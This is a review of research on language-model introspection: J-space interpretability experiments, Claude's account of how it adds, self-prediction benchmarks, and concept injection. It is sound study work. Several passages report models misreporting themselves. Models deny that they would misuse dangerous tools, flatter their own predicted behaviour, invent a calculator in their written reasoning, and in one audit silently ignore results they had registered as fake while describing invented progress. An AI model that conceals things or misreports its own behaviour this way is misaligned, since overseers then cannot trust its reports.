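|---|---|---|
| Word vectors from the J-lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The bottom row is the most informative. The remainder had a small effect on naming, and that effect disappeared when the concept could not re-enter the J-space. So most of what Claude represents about a concept seems able to produce the concept's name only by first changing the J-space part.

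Because of the equal scaling, the experiment compares only the directions of the two parts, not their natural strengths. A part with 6 or 7% of the variance naturally has only about a quarter of the full vector's length. The remainder may also contain much besides the concept, such as preparation for the kind of answer "Tell me about" calls for. Still, if the remainder held a second usable copy of the concept, exchanging it should have worked more than 5% of the time. Concept-injection experiments, in which the model has to report an added concept, gave a similar split.

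### Wrapping a line and stating its length

The line-length experiment applies the same exchange to a number. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages of several lines and set three tasks that depend on the length of a line: continuing the text, stating the length, and giving the first letter of the length written as a word. They then exchanged every number in the forties in the J-space for the corresponding number in the sixties. The table shows the results for one passage.

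| Task | Positions with a number among the top three decoded words | Normal output | Output after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 0 | Breaks the line at about the right column | Same line break |
| State the length | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give its first letter | More than 20 | F | S |

Claude never outputs a number in the first-letter task, so the numbers in the J-space can't just be early signs of a number it is about to write. They appear because Claude needs the count for a further step. The swap worked, but imprecisely. It should have turned 46 into 66, but Claude answered 65. This may be because the J-space usually holds several neighbouring numbers at once.

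Across 11 passages, Claude did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. The J-space contained almost no numbers during continuation, some when Claude was asked for the length, and the most when it was asked for the first letter. The exchange reliably changed the answers to both questions but did not change the line breaks.

The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than they seem. The exchange swaps the amounts of different number vectors in the activation, so it changes little if the activation contains little of any of them. The unchanged line breaks therefore partly repeat the finding that the numbers are missing. The best evidence that a count controls the line break comes from the earlier study, in which directly changing the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku moved the break. Sonnet 4.5 probably works similarly, but this experiment doesn't test that.

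It is also unclear whether the count Claude states is the one it uses to break lines. When asked for the length, Claude might convert its existing count into a number word, or it might start a separate count. The two counts could differ, like the 42 and 45 in the example of an honest but inaccurate reply. Researchers could test this by altering the count that controls the line break and checking whether the stated length also changes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues altered only the number in the J-space.

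### Naming a language and writing in it

A companion experiment avoids the problem of having nothing to switch. Claude read eight passages, each in a language the text never named. It then had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage changed language partway through. The language's name appeared in the J-space about equally often in all four tasks.

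For a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the positions of the question. When asked to name the language, Claude answered "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Across the eight passages, the swap changed the answers to questions about the language on essentially every trial, but had little effect on continuing the passage or detecting the inserted sentence.

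Here the word was present and swapping it did have an effect, so the unaffected continuation is much better evidence than the unaffected line breaks. The researchers also did not change the activations for the passage itself. Claude could in principle have used those to name the language correctly, but its answer matched the edited word.

After the exchange, Claude calls the passage French but would continue it in Spanish, because its answer depends on a representation that now encodes French, while a different representation controls the continuation. A model can therefore do a task correctly and report it falsely without trying to hide anything. The experimenters created this mismatch, so it doesn't show how often one occurs in normal use.

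Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues call continuing a text "automatic" and naming its language "flexible". These labels explain less than they appear to. The researchers suggest that one could define automatic processing as whatever doesn't need the J-space, but then it is true by definition that automatic tasks don't need it. They say they cannot yet predict which tasks will use the J-space.

### What a question can bring into words

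The line-length result suggests that asking a question can make information reportable. Part of speech behaves the same way. In one comparison, Claude read identical passages after being asked either to predict the next word or to name its part of speech. Claude predicted an adjective in the first case, but "adjective" appeared in the J-space only in the second. The researchers found similar results for verb tense, British or American spelling, formality, tone, and singular or plural.

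In these tests, the question came before the passage. A transformer computes each position from the text up to that point, so a later question can't change the activations already computed for the passage. Claude would have to recover the information from those activations while reading the question. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about how Claude answers questions about something it has already done, such as why it broke a line where it did.

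The result also depends on how the request is worded. When the researchers told Claude to count the characters in each line silently, the J-space after a 40-character line contained "forty", along with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". They worded the instruction several ways, sometimes asking for the count directly and sometimes asking Claude to work out the column number. Depending on the wording, 14% to 56% of the top-ranked numbers in Claude Opus 4.5 matched the true length. A single failed question is therefore poor evidence that a model can't report a count.

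An instruction can also put a word into the J-space that doesn't match the text. The researchers showed Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. The word "python" became much stronger in the J-space. The output of a Python probe that excluded the J-space hardly changed, although that probe responded strongly to real Python code. So a word in the J-space might reflect an instruction instead of Claude's underlying representation of the text.

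Other information may never become reportable. To estimate how much, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many recurring features. After excluding features that mainly trigger the next word, they found that at most about 15% of features at any layer lined up closely with a few word vectors. The rest included features for the loop variable in a countdown loop, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headings in academic papers.

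Claude may still be able to report some of what the other 85% of features represent. The count for line breaking also stays outside the J-space while Claude continues a text, but a question brings a number in. Claude can presumably say that a citation's page range starts with a 3 if someone asks. But it may never be able to report the feature's role in the computation, such as the fact that Claude tracks that digit separately. The paper doesn't test this, because nobody asked Claude about each feature and checked whether a matching word appeared.

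### Withholding a word

One experiment in the paper tests a simple version of concealment. Claude read sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either the country described or a different one.

On 63 such items, the researchers removed the word vector for the implied concept, here "France", from either the early or the late part of the range of layers where the J-space is active. Removing it late made Claude less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it early had almost no effect when Claude was asked to name the concept, but made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the vector for another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect.

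So Claude seems to need an early representation of the word to avoid saying it. If more serious concealment works the same way, a withheld answer should leave a trace in the J-space that missing information would not. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, for example, Claude searched for recent research, and the auditor returned fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. Claude's reply ignored these results and described invented progress in the field. Its J-space had contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while it was reading the results, so Claude had registered them even though it didn't mention them.

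A word in the J-space doesn't by itself show that Claude intends to hide it. Telling Claude not to think about a concept put that concept into its J-space about as often as mentioning it did. But the avoidance experiment used an explicit instruction and a single, easily named concept, and a trained habit of leaving something out might work differently.

### Removing the strongest words

If the J-space carries information between steps of reasoning, removing its contents should impair some abilities more than others. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, over narrower or wider ranges of layers. Anthropic's summary describes this as "deleting the J-space entirely", which overstates it, because weaker words remained and the researchers spared any word that was among Claude's ten most likely next words.

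Even when the intervention covered the widest range of layers, Claude did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. At summarising, translating, solving analogies and writing sonnets, Sonnet 4.5 did worse than an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when Claude could write out its working, probably because the text then held the intermediate results.

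Removing the J-space's contents breaks some kinds of reasoning, so the J-space does more than display results from elsewhere in the network. But this experiment shows little about whether reports need the J-space, because the researchers did not remove the words that Claude was about to say. The exchanges are better evidence that they do.

The researchers also removed J-space contents while Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 described what they were experiencing. The descriptions stayed fluent but became flatter and more mechanical. The same happened when the models described another person's experience, such as waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to support language about experience in general, and the result doesn't show that the models' descriptions of themselves come from observing their own states.

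### Where the J-lens could miss a number

The claim that the count is not in a reportable form assumes the J-lens would find such a form if it existed. The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can't represent a concept whose name spans several tokens. It detected "blackmail" only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The researchers built an extension that handles longer words by averaging activations from passages where the word would come next, and it did much better on questions with a multi-token intermediate step. Both methods could still miss an idea that has no short name.

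Two-digit numbers appeared in Claude when a question called for them, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain why they were missing during continuation. Vocabulary could be a bigger problem in other models. Nanda points out that many models split numbers into separate digits. In those models, a J-lens with one vector per token would have no vector for 46, so failing to find 46 would be much weaker evidence that it was absent.

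The J-lens is also unreliable in roughly the first third of the layers, where its output is mostly noise. Either those layers contain nothing close to being put into words, or the averaged Jacobian is a poor guide that far from the output. If Claude keeps its line count in the early layers, failing to decode a number there would tell us little. The change at about 38% of the network's depth seems real, because an experiment that didn't depend on the J-lens also found a change there. When the researchers fed Claude a blend of two country names, the early layers reflected the blend, while later layers settled on one country or the other.

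The most relevant problem is with small integers. The researchers swapped words in the J-space on questions about countries, months, animals and small numbers. Claude's answer changed to match the swap in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but in none with numbers. In the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, however, swapping the intermediate results 21 and 42 worked, while swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect. Claude may add small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match their word vectors.

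With line breaking too, the count might be in a form that only the line-breaking machinery can use, or in a more widely usable form that the J-lens doesn't detect. Testing whether the count can affect other tasks without any number appearing in the J-space would help distinguish these explanations.

Nanda considers the J-lens a useful approximation that will miss some concepts and falsely detect others. He found the evidence for some kind of internal working memory overwhelming and replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, but was not convinced of every detail about its structure. In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, distinguish the J-space from any true workspace it approximates. They accept that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning. But these could become available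 through several unrelated mechanisms. In that case, no single place would contain everything a model can report.

### How far the comparison with people goes

The paper takes the idea of a workspace from a theory about the human brain. In this theory, specialised processes unconsciously handle tasks such as recognising faces or keeping one's balance. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to many processes, including speech. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, assess the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

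They find several close parallels. Claude can report what is in its J-space, use it for many different tasks, and carry out routine processing without it. They highlight the line-length result as a case where the same information moves from automatic use to deliberate access when a task requires it.

Dehaene and Naccache also list important differences. In people, a stimulus at the threshold of awareness tends to produce either a strong, widespread response or a brief one that dies away. They asked for evidence of a similar all-or-nothing response in Claude, and Anthropic added the experiment with blended country names. Dehaene and Naccache consider the result encouraging but say that the effect "remains to be fully demonstrated".

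The two workspaces may also differ in capacity. Human working memory holds perhaps three or four items. The J-space holds about 25 word vectors, but many of these are near-synonyms or aspects of one idea. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer.

The brain's workspace also relies on activity that loops back and sustains itself, whereas a transformer passes information forward through its layers once for each token. Claude can write text and read it back, but Dehaene and Naccache think it lacks the brain's spontaneous activity. They also expect any representation Claude has of itself to be very different from a person's, because it has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

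The part of their theory most important for self-report is self-monitoring, a system's ability to represent its own states and errors. Finding "forty" in the J-space does not show self-monitoring, because the number describes the line, not the counting. Other words are more suggestive of it. When Claude held citrus fruits in mind while copying an unrelated sentence, its J-space contained "thinking" and "imagine" as well as "orange". When the researchers told it not to think about something, the concept usually appeared anyway, and words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. In the base model, before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%.

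Dehaene and Naccache count these words as early signs of self-monitoring. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues are more cautious, because the words might be a response to the instruction rather than to Claude's failure to follow it. Comparing trials where the concept appeared with trials where it didn't would help, but the concept appeared in nearly every trial with these prompts.

A system can represent some of its own activity in a workspace and still explain that activity inaccurately. People can often report the steps of slow, deliberate reasoning, but they also invent explanations for their own behaviour. In studies of choice blindness, they fail to notice that the outcome in front of them isn't the one they chose. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that Claude's access to its own processing has similar limits. Their example is addition, where a model's description of its method has little to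 do with how it got the answer.

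## Mental addition and self-prediction: answers taken from general knowledge

The addition example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces particular answers. They trained a substitute for part of the network, made up of 30 million features. A feature is a unit that is usually off and turns on for something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers mapped which features activated which others, then checked the map by changing features in the real model.

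### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Claude answers 95 without writing any working. Two parallel paths through the network contribute to the answer. One estimates the rough size of the sum, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other determines the last digit. A feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and it activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

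The same table entry is active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one academic citation, Claude had to predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. The journal's first volume came out around 1960, so the year can be found by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The entry therefore affects last digits as its label suggests.

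When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. They found the same features behind the answer in this conversation as in the bare sum, so Claude had not switched methods for the conversation. Its explanation is partly right, since the last digit does come from 6 plus 9. But the map contains no carried 1. The rough-size path takes the place of the carry, and Claude's explanation leaves that path out.

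To lie about its method, Claude would need to represent the true method and state a different one. It represents the numbers and their sum and has knowledge of textbook arithmetic, but the researchers found no representation of its own procedure, so its explanation doesn't seem to be a lie. The explanation isn't a report either, because nothing suggests that the two paths caused it. Claude would probably describe carrying the 1 no matter how it had reached 95.

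But the evidence for a missing representation has gaps. Lindsey and colleagues traced the features that led to "95", not the ones that led to the explanation. Their method doesn't explain how attention heads determine which positions to attend to, and it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The features that did the adding also stay in the activations at earlier positions, where they could in principle be accessed through attention from later tokens. A better test would disable one of the paths, or get Claude to use another method, and check whether the explanation changed.

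Lindsey and colleagues suggest why Claude's explanation of addition differs from the method it uses. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its circuits for adding developed because they produced correct answers. Nothing in this process rewards an explanation for matching the circuits.

Training can link a model's answers to its internal state when the training goal requires it. Anthropic trains Claude not to invent facts about people it doesn't know. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that push it towards saying it can't answer. These are on by default in a chat, and features for familiar names suppress them. Claude declined to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown name, plays. When the researchers turned up the features for familiar names, it named a sport. These features only roughly indicate what Claude knows. For example,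 Claude recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy but credited him with a famous paper he didn't write.

Written reasoning can also be accurate or invented, and both kinds can look like ordinary working. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it computing the square root of 64, as its text described. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, it claimed to have used a calculator that it didn't have. In another version, the user suggested a final answer, and Claude worked backwards from it to find an intermediate value that would lead to it.

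### People's explanations of their own choices

In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour in much the same way. In one of their experiments, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in such cases draw on common beliefs about why someone prefers one product to another. Outsiders who only hear about the situation often give the same explanations, because they hold the same beliefs.

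Like Claude, the shoppers had a plausible theory and no apparent access to the process. The comparison fits addition less well, because a person who adds 36 and 59 on paper does carry the 1 and can report doing so. Claude's explanation would be accurate for many of the people who wrote its training text, but not for Claude. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about the contents of their minds, such as what they are attending to or planning, and doubted only that people know the processes behind those contents. With a language model, researchers have to test knowledge of both the contents and the processes.

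Comparing self-reports with outsiders' accounts is useful for studying models too. If a model's account of itself comes from general knowledge, another model should be able to give an equally accurate one.

### Judging a sentence and assigning it a probability

Language is a convenient subject for this test, because researchers can measure directly how probable a model finds any sentence. They can then ask the model which of two sentences is better English and see whether its judgement follows its own probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, did this with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. For two sentences that differ in one feature, the direct measure of a model's preference is

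$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The prompted measure, $\Delta_{\text{prompt}}$, is how much more strongly the model favours the first sentence when asked, averaged over both orders of presentation.

A model's judgements might match its own probabilities better than they match another model's only because any model is most similar to itself. Song and colleagues therefore included nearly identical models, such as versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. They correlated each model's judgements with every model's probabilities to test whether a model's judgements matched its own probabilities more closely than similarity would predict.

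The models judged grammar well above chance, and those with at least 70 billion parameters gave more accurate answers when prompted than their probabilities did. But on the 294 sentence pairs that left room for disagreement, the correlation between judgements and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A simpler task, choosing which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result, including on nonsense sentences with no correct answer to guide the choice.

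The comparison with near-identical models has limited power to detect self-knowledge, because versions of OLMo 2 trained with different random seeds agreed with each other about as well as a model agrees with itself. That leaves little room for a model to show an advantage in predicting itself. Comparisons with less similar models don't have this problem, and they showed no advantage either after adjusting for similarity. Song and colleagues accept that larger closed models might do better. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) also stresses that the conclusion rests on a null result.

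That reply also raises the possibility that a model judges sentences with different knowledge from the knowledge it uses to write them. Its judgements would then not be introspective, but they could still be good judgements about English. The model could also reject a sentence it would readily produce without hiding anything. Claude showed the same separation between judging and writing when it called a Spanish passage French and went on writing in Spanish.

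### Predicting how one will behave

Most users care more about a model's conduct than its grammar. A developer might want to know, for example, whether a model would give in to a user who wrongly insists that it has made a mistake. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour on nine evaluations, on topics such as demographic bias, cheating for points and breaking company policy. They tested nine models and ran three of them (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries in total.

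In one evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model gave in to pressure and abandoned a correct answer in each of many academic subjects. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across subjects. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the differences between subjects perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they didn't track them at all. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject. Blandfort and Pawar scored constant predictions like this as 0.

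The researchers included only a description of the situation in some questions and the exact test items in others. They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and tried to predict the tested model's behaviour from the other models' answers about themselves. The table gives the average correlations with the tested model's behaviour.

| Information given | Model's answer about itself | Its answer about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
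|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

It clearly helped to see the items, but it didn't help to ask the model about itself. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is well within the margin of error. The 0.35 figure has an unfair advantage because it averages several models' answers, which removes noise. Blandfort and Pawar also ran a comparison that avoids this advantage, scoring each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. A model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

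These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since there would be nothing specific to know. The researchers estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was its own:

$$\text{self-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{others}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{others}}$ is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. The share was about 0.04 for accuracy on academic questions, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, and about 0.97 for breaking an airline's policy when a customer demands it. The failure is therefore much more informative for the airline task. But the model saw only the opening of the exchange with the customer, and a long exchange is hard to forecast from its opening.

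Giving models a record of their own past behaviour raised the correlation to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28. Sonnet 4 might have been better at interpreting records, so the researchers also gave six of the models one another's records. On average, a model did no better with its own record than with another model's.

Two results give some evidence of self-specific information. After the researchers accounted for how other models behaved, predictions from the exact items had a small partial correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour. In another test, models predicted how a different, named model would score on academic questions they could see. Their predictions fitted their own scores slightly better (0.28) than the named model's (0.21). Reading a question seems to start the process of answering it, which affects the prediction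 whichever model it is about. This second result comes from preliminary data, and a related advantage on the same evaluation nearly vanished in the final test.

The larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the margin of error allows for a modest improvement. They were better at some predictions, but the improvement applied equally to other models. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that all these models have learned similar ideas about how AI assistants behave from text about them, and state those ideas in the first person.

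### A flattering answer to a slightly different question

Asking about "you" did consistently make the predictions more favorable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when models were given the exact items. For academic accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted slightly higher scores for themselves.

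A flattering answer can be more accurate. When models had only a description of an exam that rewarded wrong answers, they underestimated their own cheating by 2 points and overestimated that of agents in general by 31. When they had the exact items from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, they overestimated both their own lying and that of agents in general, but their own by less. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so the pattern doesn't confirm a prediction.

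The two wordings may also mean different things. When asked what "you" would do, models often stated a policy, such as that they would not do it, and then predicted exactly 0%. When asked about a typical assistant, they estimated a frequency. In an item-by-item comparison across six models, the answer about the self was exactly 0% and the answer about a typical assistant was higher in 27% of cases, while the reverse happened in 3%. Some of the apparent flattery may therefore come from models stating how they ought to behave when the user wants a forecast.

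### No access, or no report

A poor self-prediction can have many causes apart from a lack of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar list the points where a self-prediction can go wrong, from the wording of the question to the scoring of the behaviour, and match each to the relevant controls. The two that matter most here are access, where the model may never obtain the relevant information about itself, and reporting, where it may withhold or distort information it has obtained. The table shows some of the main checks.

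| Possible cause of failure | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy measurements of behaviour | Drop unreliable measurements | Predictions still weak |
| Unstable answers | Repeat the questions | Repeated answers agree closely |
| Misunderstood question | Show the exact items | Better predictions, but no advantage on the self |
| No access | Ask about AI in general and use other models' answers | At least as accurate as answers about the self |
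| Withheld report | Make admissions deniable or indirect | Some signal recovered, mostly in particular models and tasks |

Models clearly withhold some information about their own behavior, or have at least learned to deny it. On an evaluation that tempts agents to misuse dangerous tools, every model denied that it would ever misuse them, including models that did. Describing the measurement more fully sometimes increased denial. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction of its own cheating fell from 75% to 0% when the description said that cheating meant picking a wrong answer for points.

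The researchers tried several ways around this. In a list experiment, a method borrowed from surveys on sensitive topics, a model says only how many of several listed behaviours it would engage in. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimate for that behaviour, without the model having to admit to it in any single answer. The method recovered no usable information in six models, and the average correlation was 0.00. Asking in slang, with a reassurance that models do this all the time, got Llama 4 Maverick to stop denying the behaviour involving dangerous tools and produced a correlation of 0.47. This didn't work for the other models they tried.

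Models did better when forced to choose which of two situations was more likely to make them misbehave. From descriptions alone, they reached an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.04 for direct questions. The forced choice let them answer without admitting to any particular rate. But their answers to the question about AI agents in general had already shown that much of the suppressed information was general knowledge. The answer a model withholds about itself can be based on what it knows of other assistants, so removing the denial doesn't necessarily reveal self-knowledge.

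Some models also distorted their reports rather than withholding them. They rated themselves as most steadfast in the subjects where they gave in most. Their answers became useful once the researchers reversed them, so these models had some relevant information but reported it wrongly. This happened mainly in the evaluation of whether models give in to users.

Withholding therefore explains part of the result, mostly where the behaviour sounds bad. It doesn't easily explain why models that were shown the exact items predicted other models' behaviour about as well as their own. The researchers acknowledge that their tests can't fully rule out strategic misreporting. A model that consistently gave a generic answer instead of a true one would produce much the same data.

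### Models that can predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found clearer evidence of self-knowledge in an earlier study, *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict a property of a reply they had not given, without writing out any reasoning first. For example, a model might see "Near the summits of Mount" and have to name the second character of the word it would write next. If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u".

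Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same examples to see whether they could learn to predict it equally well. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. More training data barely improved the other models' predictions.

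Binder and colleagues next changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the training questions were about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If it had relied on a memorised description of its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

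Song and colleagues object that two models can differ for reasons unrelated to introspection, so a fair comparison needs a second model very similar to the first. The change-of-behaviour result is harder to explain this way, because it compares a model with its own earlier self. Binder and colleagues propose that the model starts to compute the reply it would give and then reads the requested property from that computation. If so, the ability should fail when the reply is too long to compute in one pass, and it did fail for properties such as the name of the main character in a story. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to a user. Llama scored 74.5% when predicting itself, and GPT-4o scored 76.5% when predicting Llama.

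The study differs from *Strangers to Themselves* mainly in what the model has to predict. A model's response to one prompt can be present in its activations when it makes the prediction, but how often it gives in across hundreds of conversations is a fact about its general behaviour that may not be present in any single computation.

Blandfort and Pawar tested this difference by giving four models the kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that fine-tuning can connect existing information to the answer when a model predicts a single response. For behaviour across situations, there may be no such information to connect, so training can only teach the model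 a fact about itself.

Training on the rates themselves did teach models such facts. All four improved at predicting the kind of behaviour they had been trained on, and on demographic bias they kept some improvement specific to predicting themselves. But the training also changed their behaviour, so a model's predictions could partly describe how it behaved before training. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other evaluations. Nobody has yet run the most direct test, which is to probe a model's activations for its overall rate while it answers.

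General knowledge doesn't explain every accurate self-report. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to choose between options such as flats, using randomly generated weights for features such as natural light and quiet. The models could then report the weights with some accuracy, and further training in explaining their choices made the reports more accurate. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have inferred them from general knowledge of what buyers want.

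Such a weight, like a tendency to give in, affects behaviour across many situations. But it is also used in every choice, so it may be present in the activations each time in a way that an overall rate is not. The fine-tuning had also made the weights unusually important to the model. Models can describe some other habits from fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that they know the tendencies they acquired in ordinary training.

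### Ratings of mood

A mood rating concerns the model's state at one moment, so the relevant information could be in its activations. Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, tested this with 40 conversations of ten turns each. After each turn, the model was asked in a separate copy of the conversation to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9. Martorell compared the rating with the output of a probe trained to distinguish "happy" from "sad" in the activations. The probe measures a direction associated with these words, not whether the model feels anything.

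When Llama 3.2 3B gave its most likely number, it produced only one or a few different values, which looked like a stock answer. But the probabilities behind that choice give an average rating:

$$E[\text{rating}] = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i \, P(i)$$

A model that assigns 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8 always answers "7", but its average rating is 7.4. If the split moves to 55% and 45%, the answer stays the same but the average rises to 7.45. Averages calculated this way had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with the probe's readings from before the question, across four pairs of states. Adding the probe's direction to the activations also moved the ratings as expected. Martorell concluded that such ratings could help track a model's internal states during a conversation.

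For some states, the link was closer in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, where the probe's reading accounted for up to about 93% of the variation in the ratings. Models from other families only partly showed the effect. The correlations alone don't demonstrate privileged access, because the tone of a conversation, which an outsider can also read, could affect both the probe and the rating. The experiments that added directions are better evidence that the ratings depend on the model's internal state, because they changed the activations directly.

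## Injected concepts: signals that the model denies

When Martorell added a direction for happiness to a model's activations, its mood ratings moved as expected, but nobody could say which rating would have been correct. Concept injection avoids this problem because the experimenter knows whether a concept was injected. If a model denies a real injection, its answer is wrong, and the experimenter can look inside the network for the reason.

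### How concept injection works

The standard procedure comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested nine Claude models. Lindsey first made concept vectors for 50 random words, such as "bread", by subtracting the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector at one layer while the model read the question and wrote its reply:

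$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_{\text{concept}}$$

The models usually did not detect the concept when the strength $\alpha$ was too low, and their output rambled about the concept or became garbled when it was too high. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best in Claude Opus 4.1, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply passed only if it was coherent, said yes, named the right concept, and didn't mention that concept until after claiming to notice the thought. The rule about order excludes replies in which Claude could have discovered the injection by reading its own text. In one such reply, Claude denied any injected thought, used the unrelated word "amphitheaters", and then changed its answer.

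Opus 4.1 passed on about 20% of trials and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. It still passed on 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept of its choice if it found nothing, so it wasn't claiming to detect a thought just to be able to talk about the concept.

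The procedure follows from Lindsey's four criteria for introspection. The grader can check accuracy because the experimenter chose the concept. Comparing trials with and without an injection tests grounding, and the rule about order tests internality. Second-order representation, which here would be something like "a thought about love", is the hardest to test. If someone makes the word "love" more likely and asks a model what it is thinking about, the model could begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because that is now the likeliest word. A yes-or-no question is harder to answer this way, because making "love" more likely doesn't by itself make "yes" more likely. Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and doesn't claim to have demonstrated such a representation.

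In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model which word came to mind on reading a sentence, without mentioning injections. He then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the "bread" vector before the replaced answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for having said it. Adding the vector after the answer had no similar effect, so the model seems to compare its answer with its earlier activations. The effect was strongest when the vector was added slightly past the middle of the network, at an earlier layer than the best one for the direct question. A model may therefore use information about its own state in one task and fail to report it in another.

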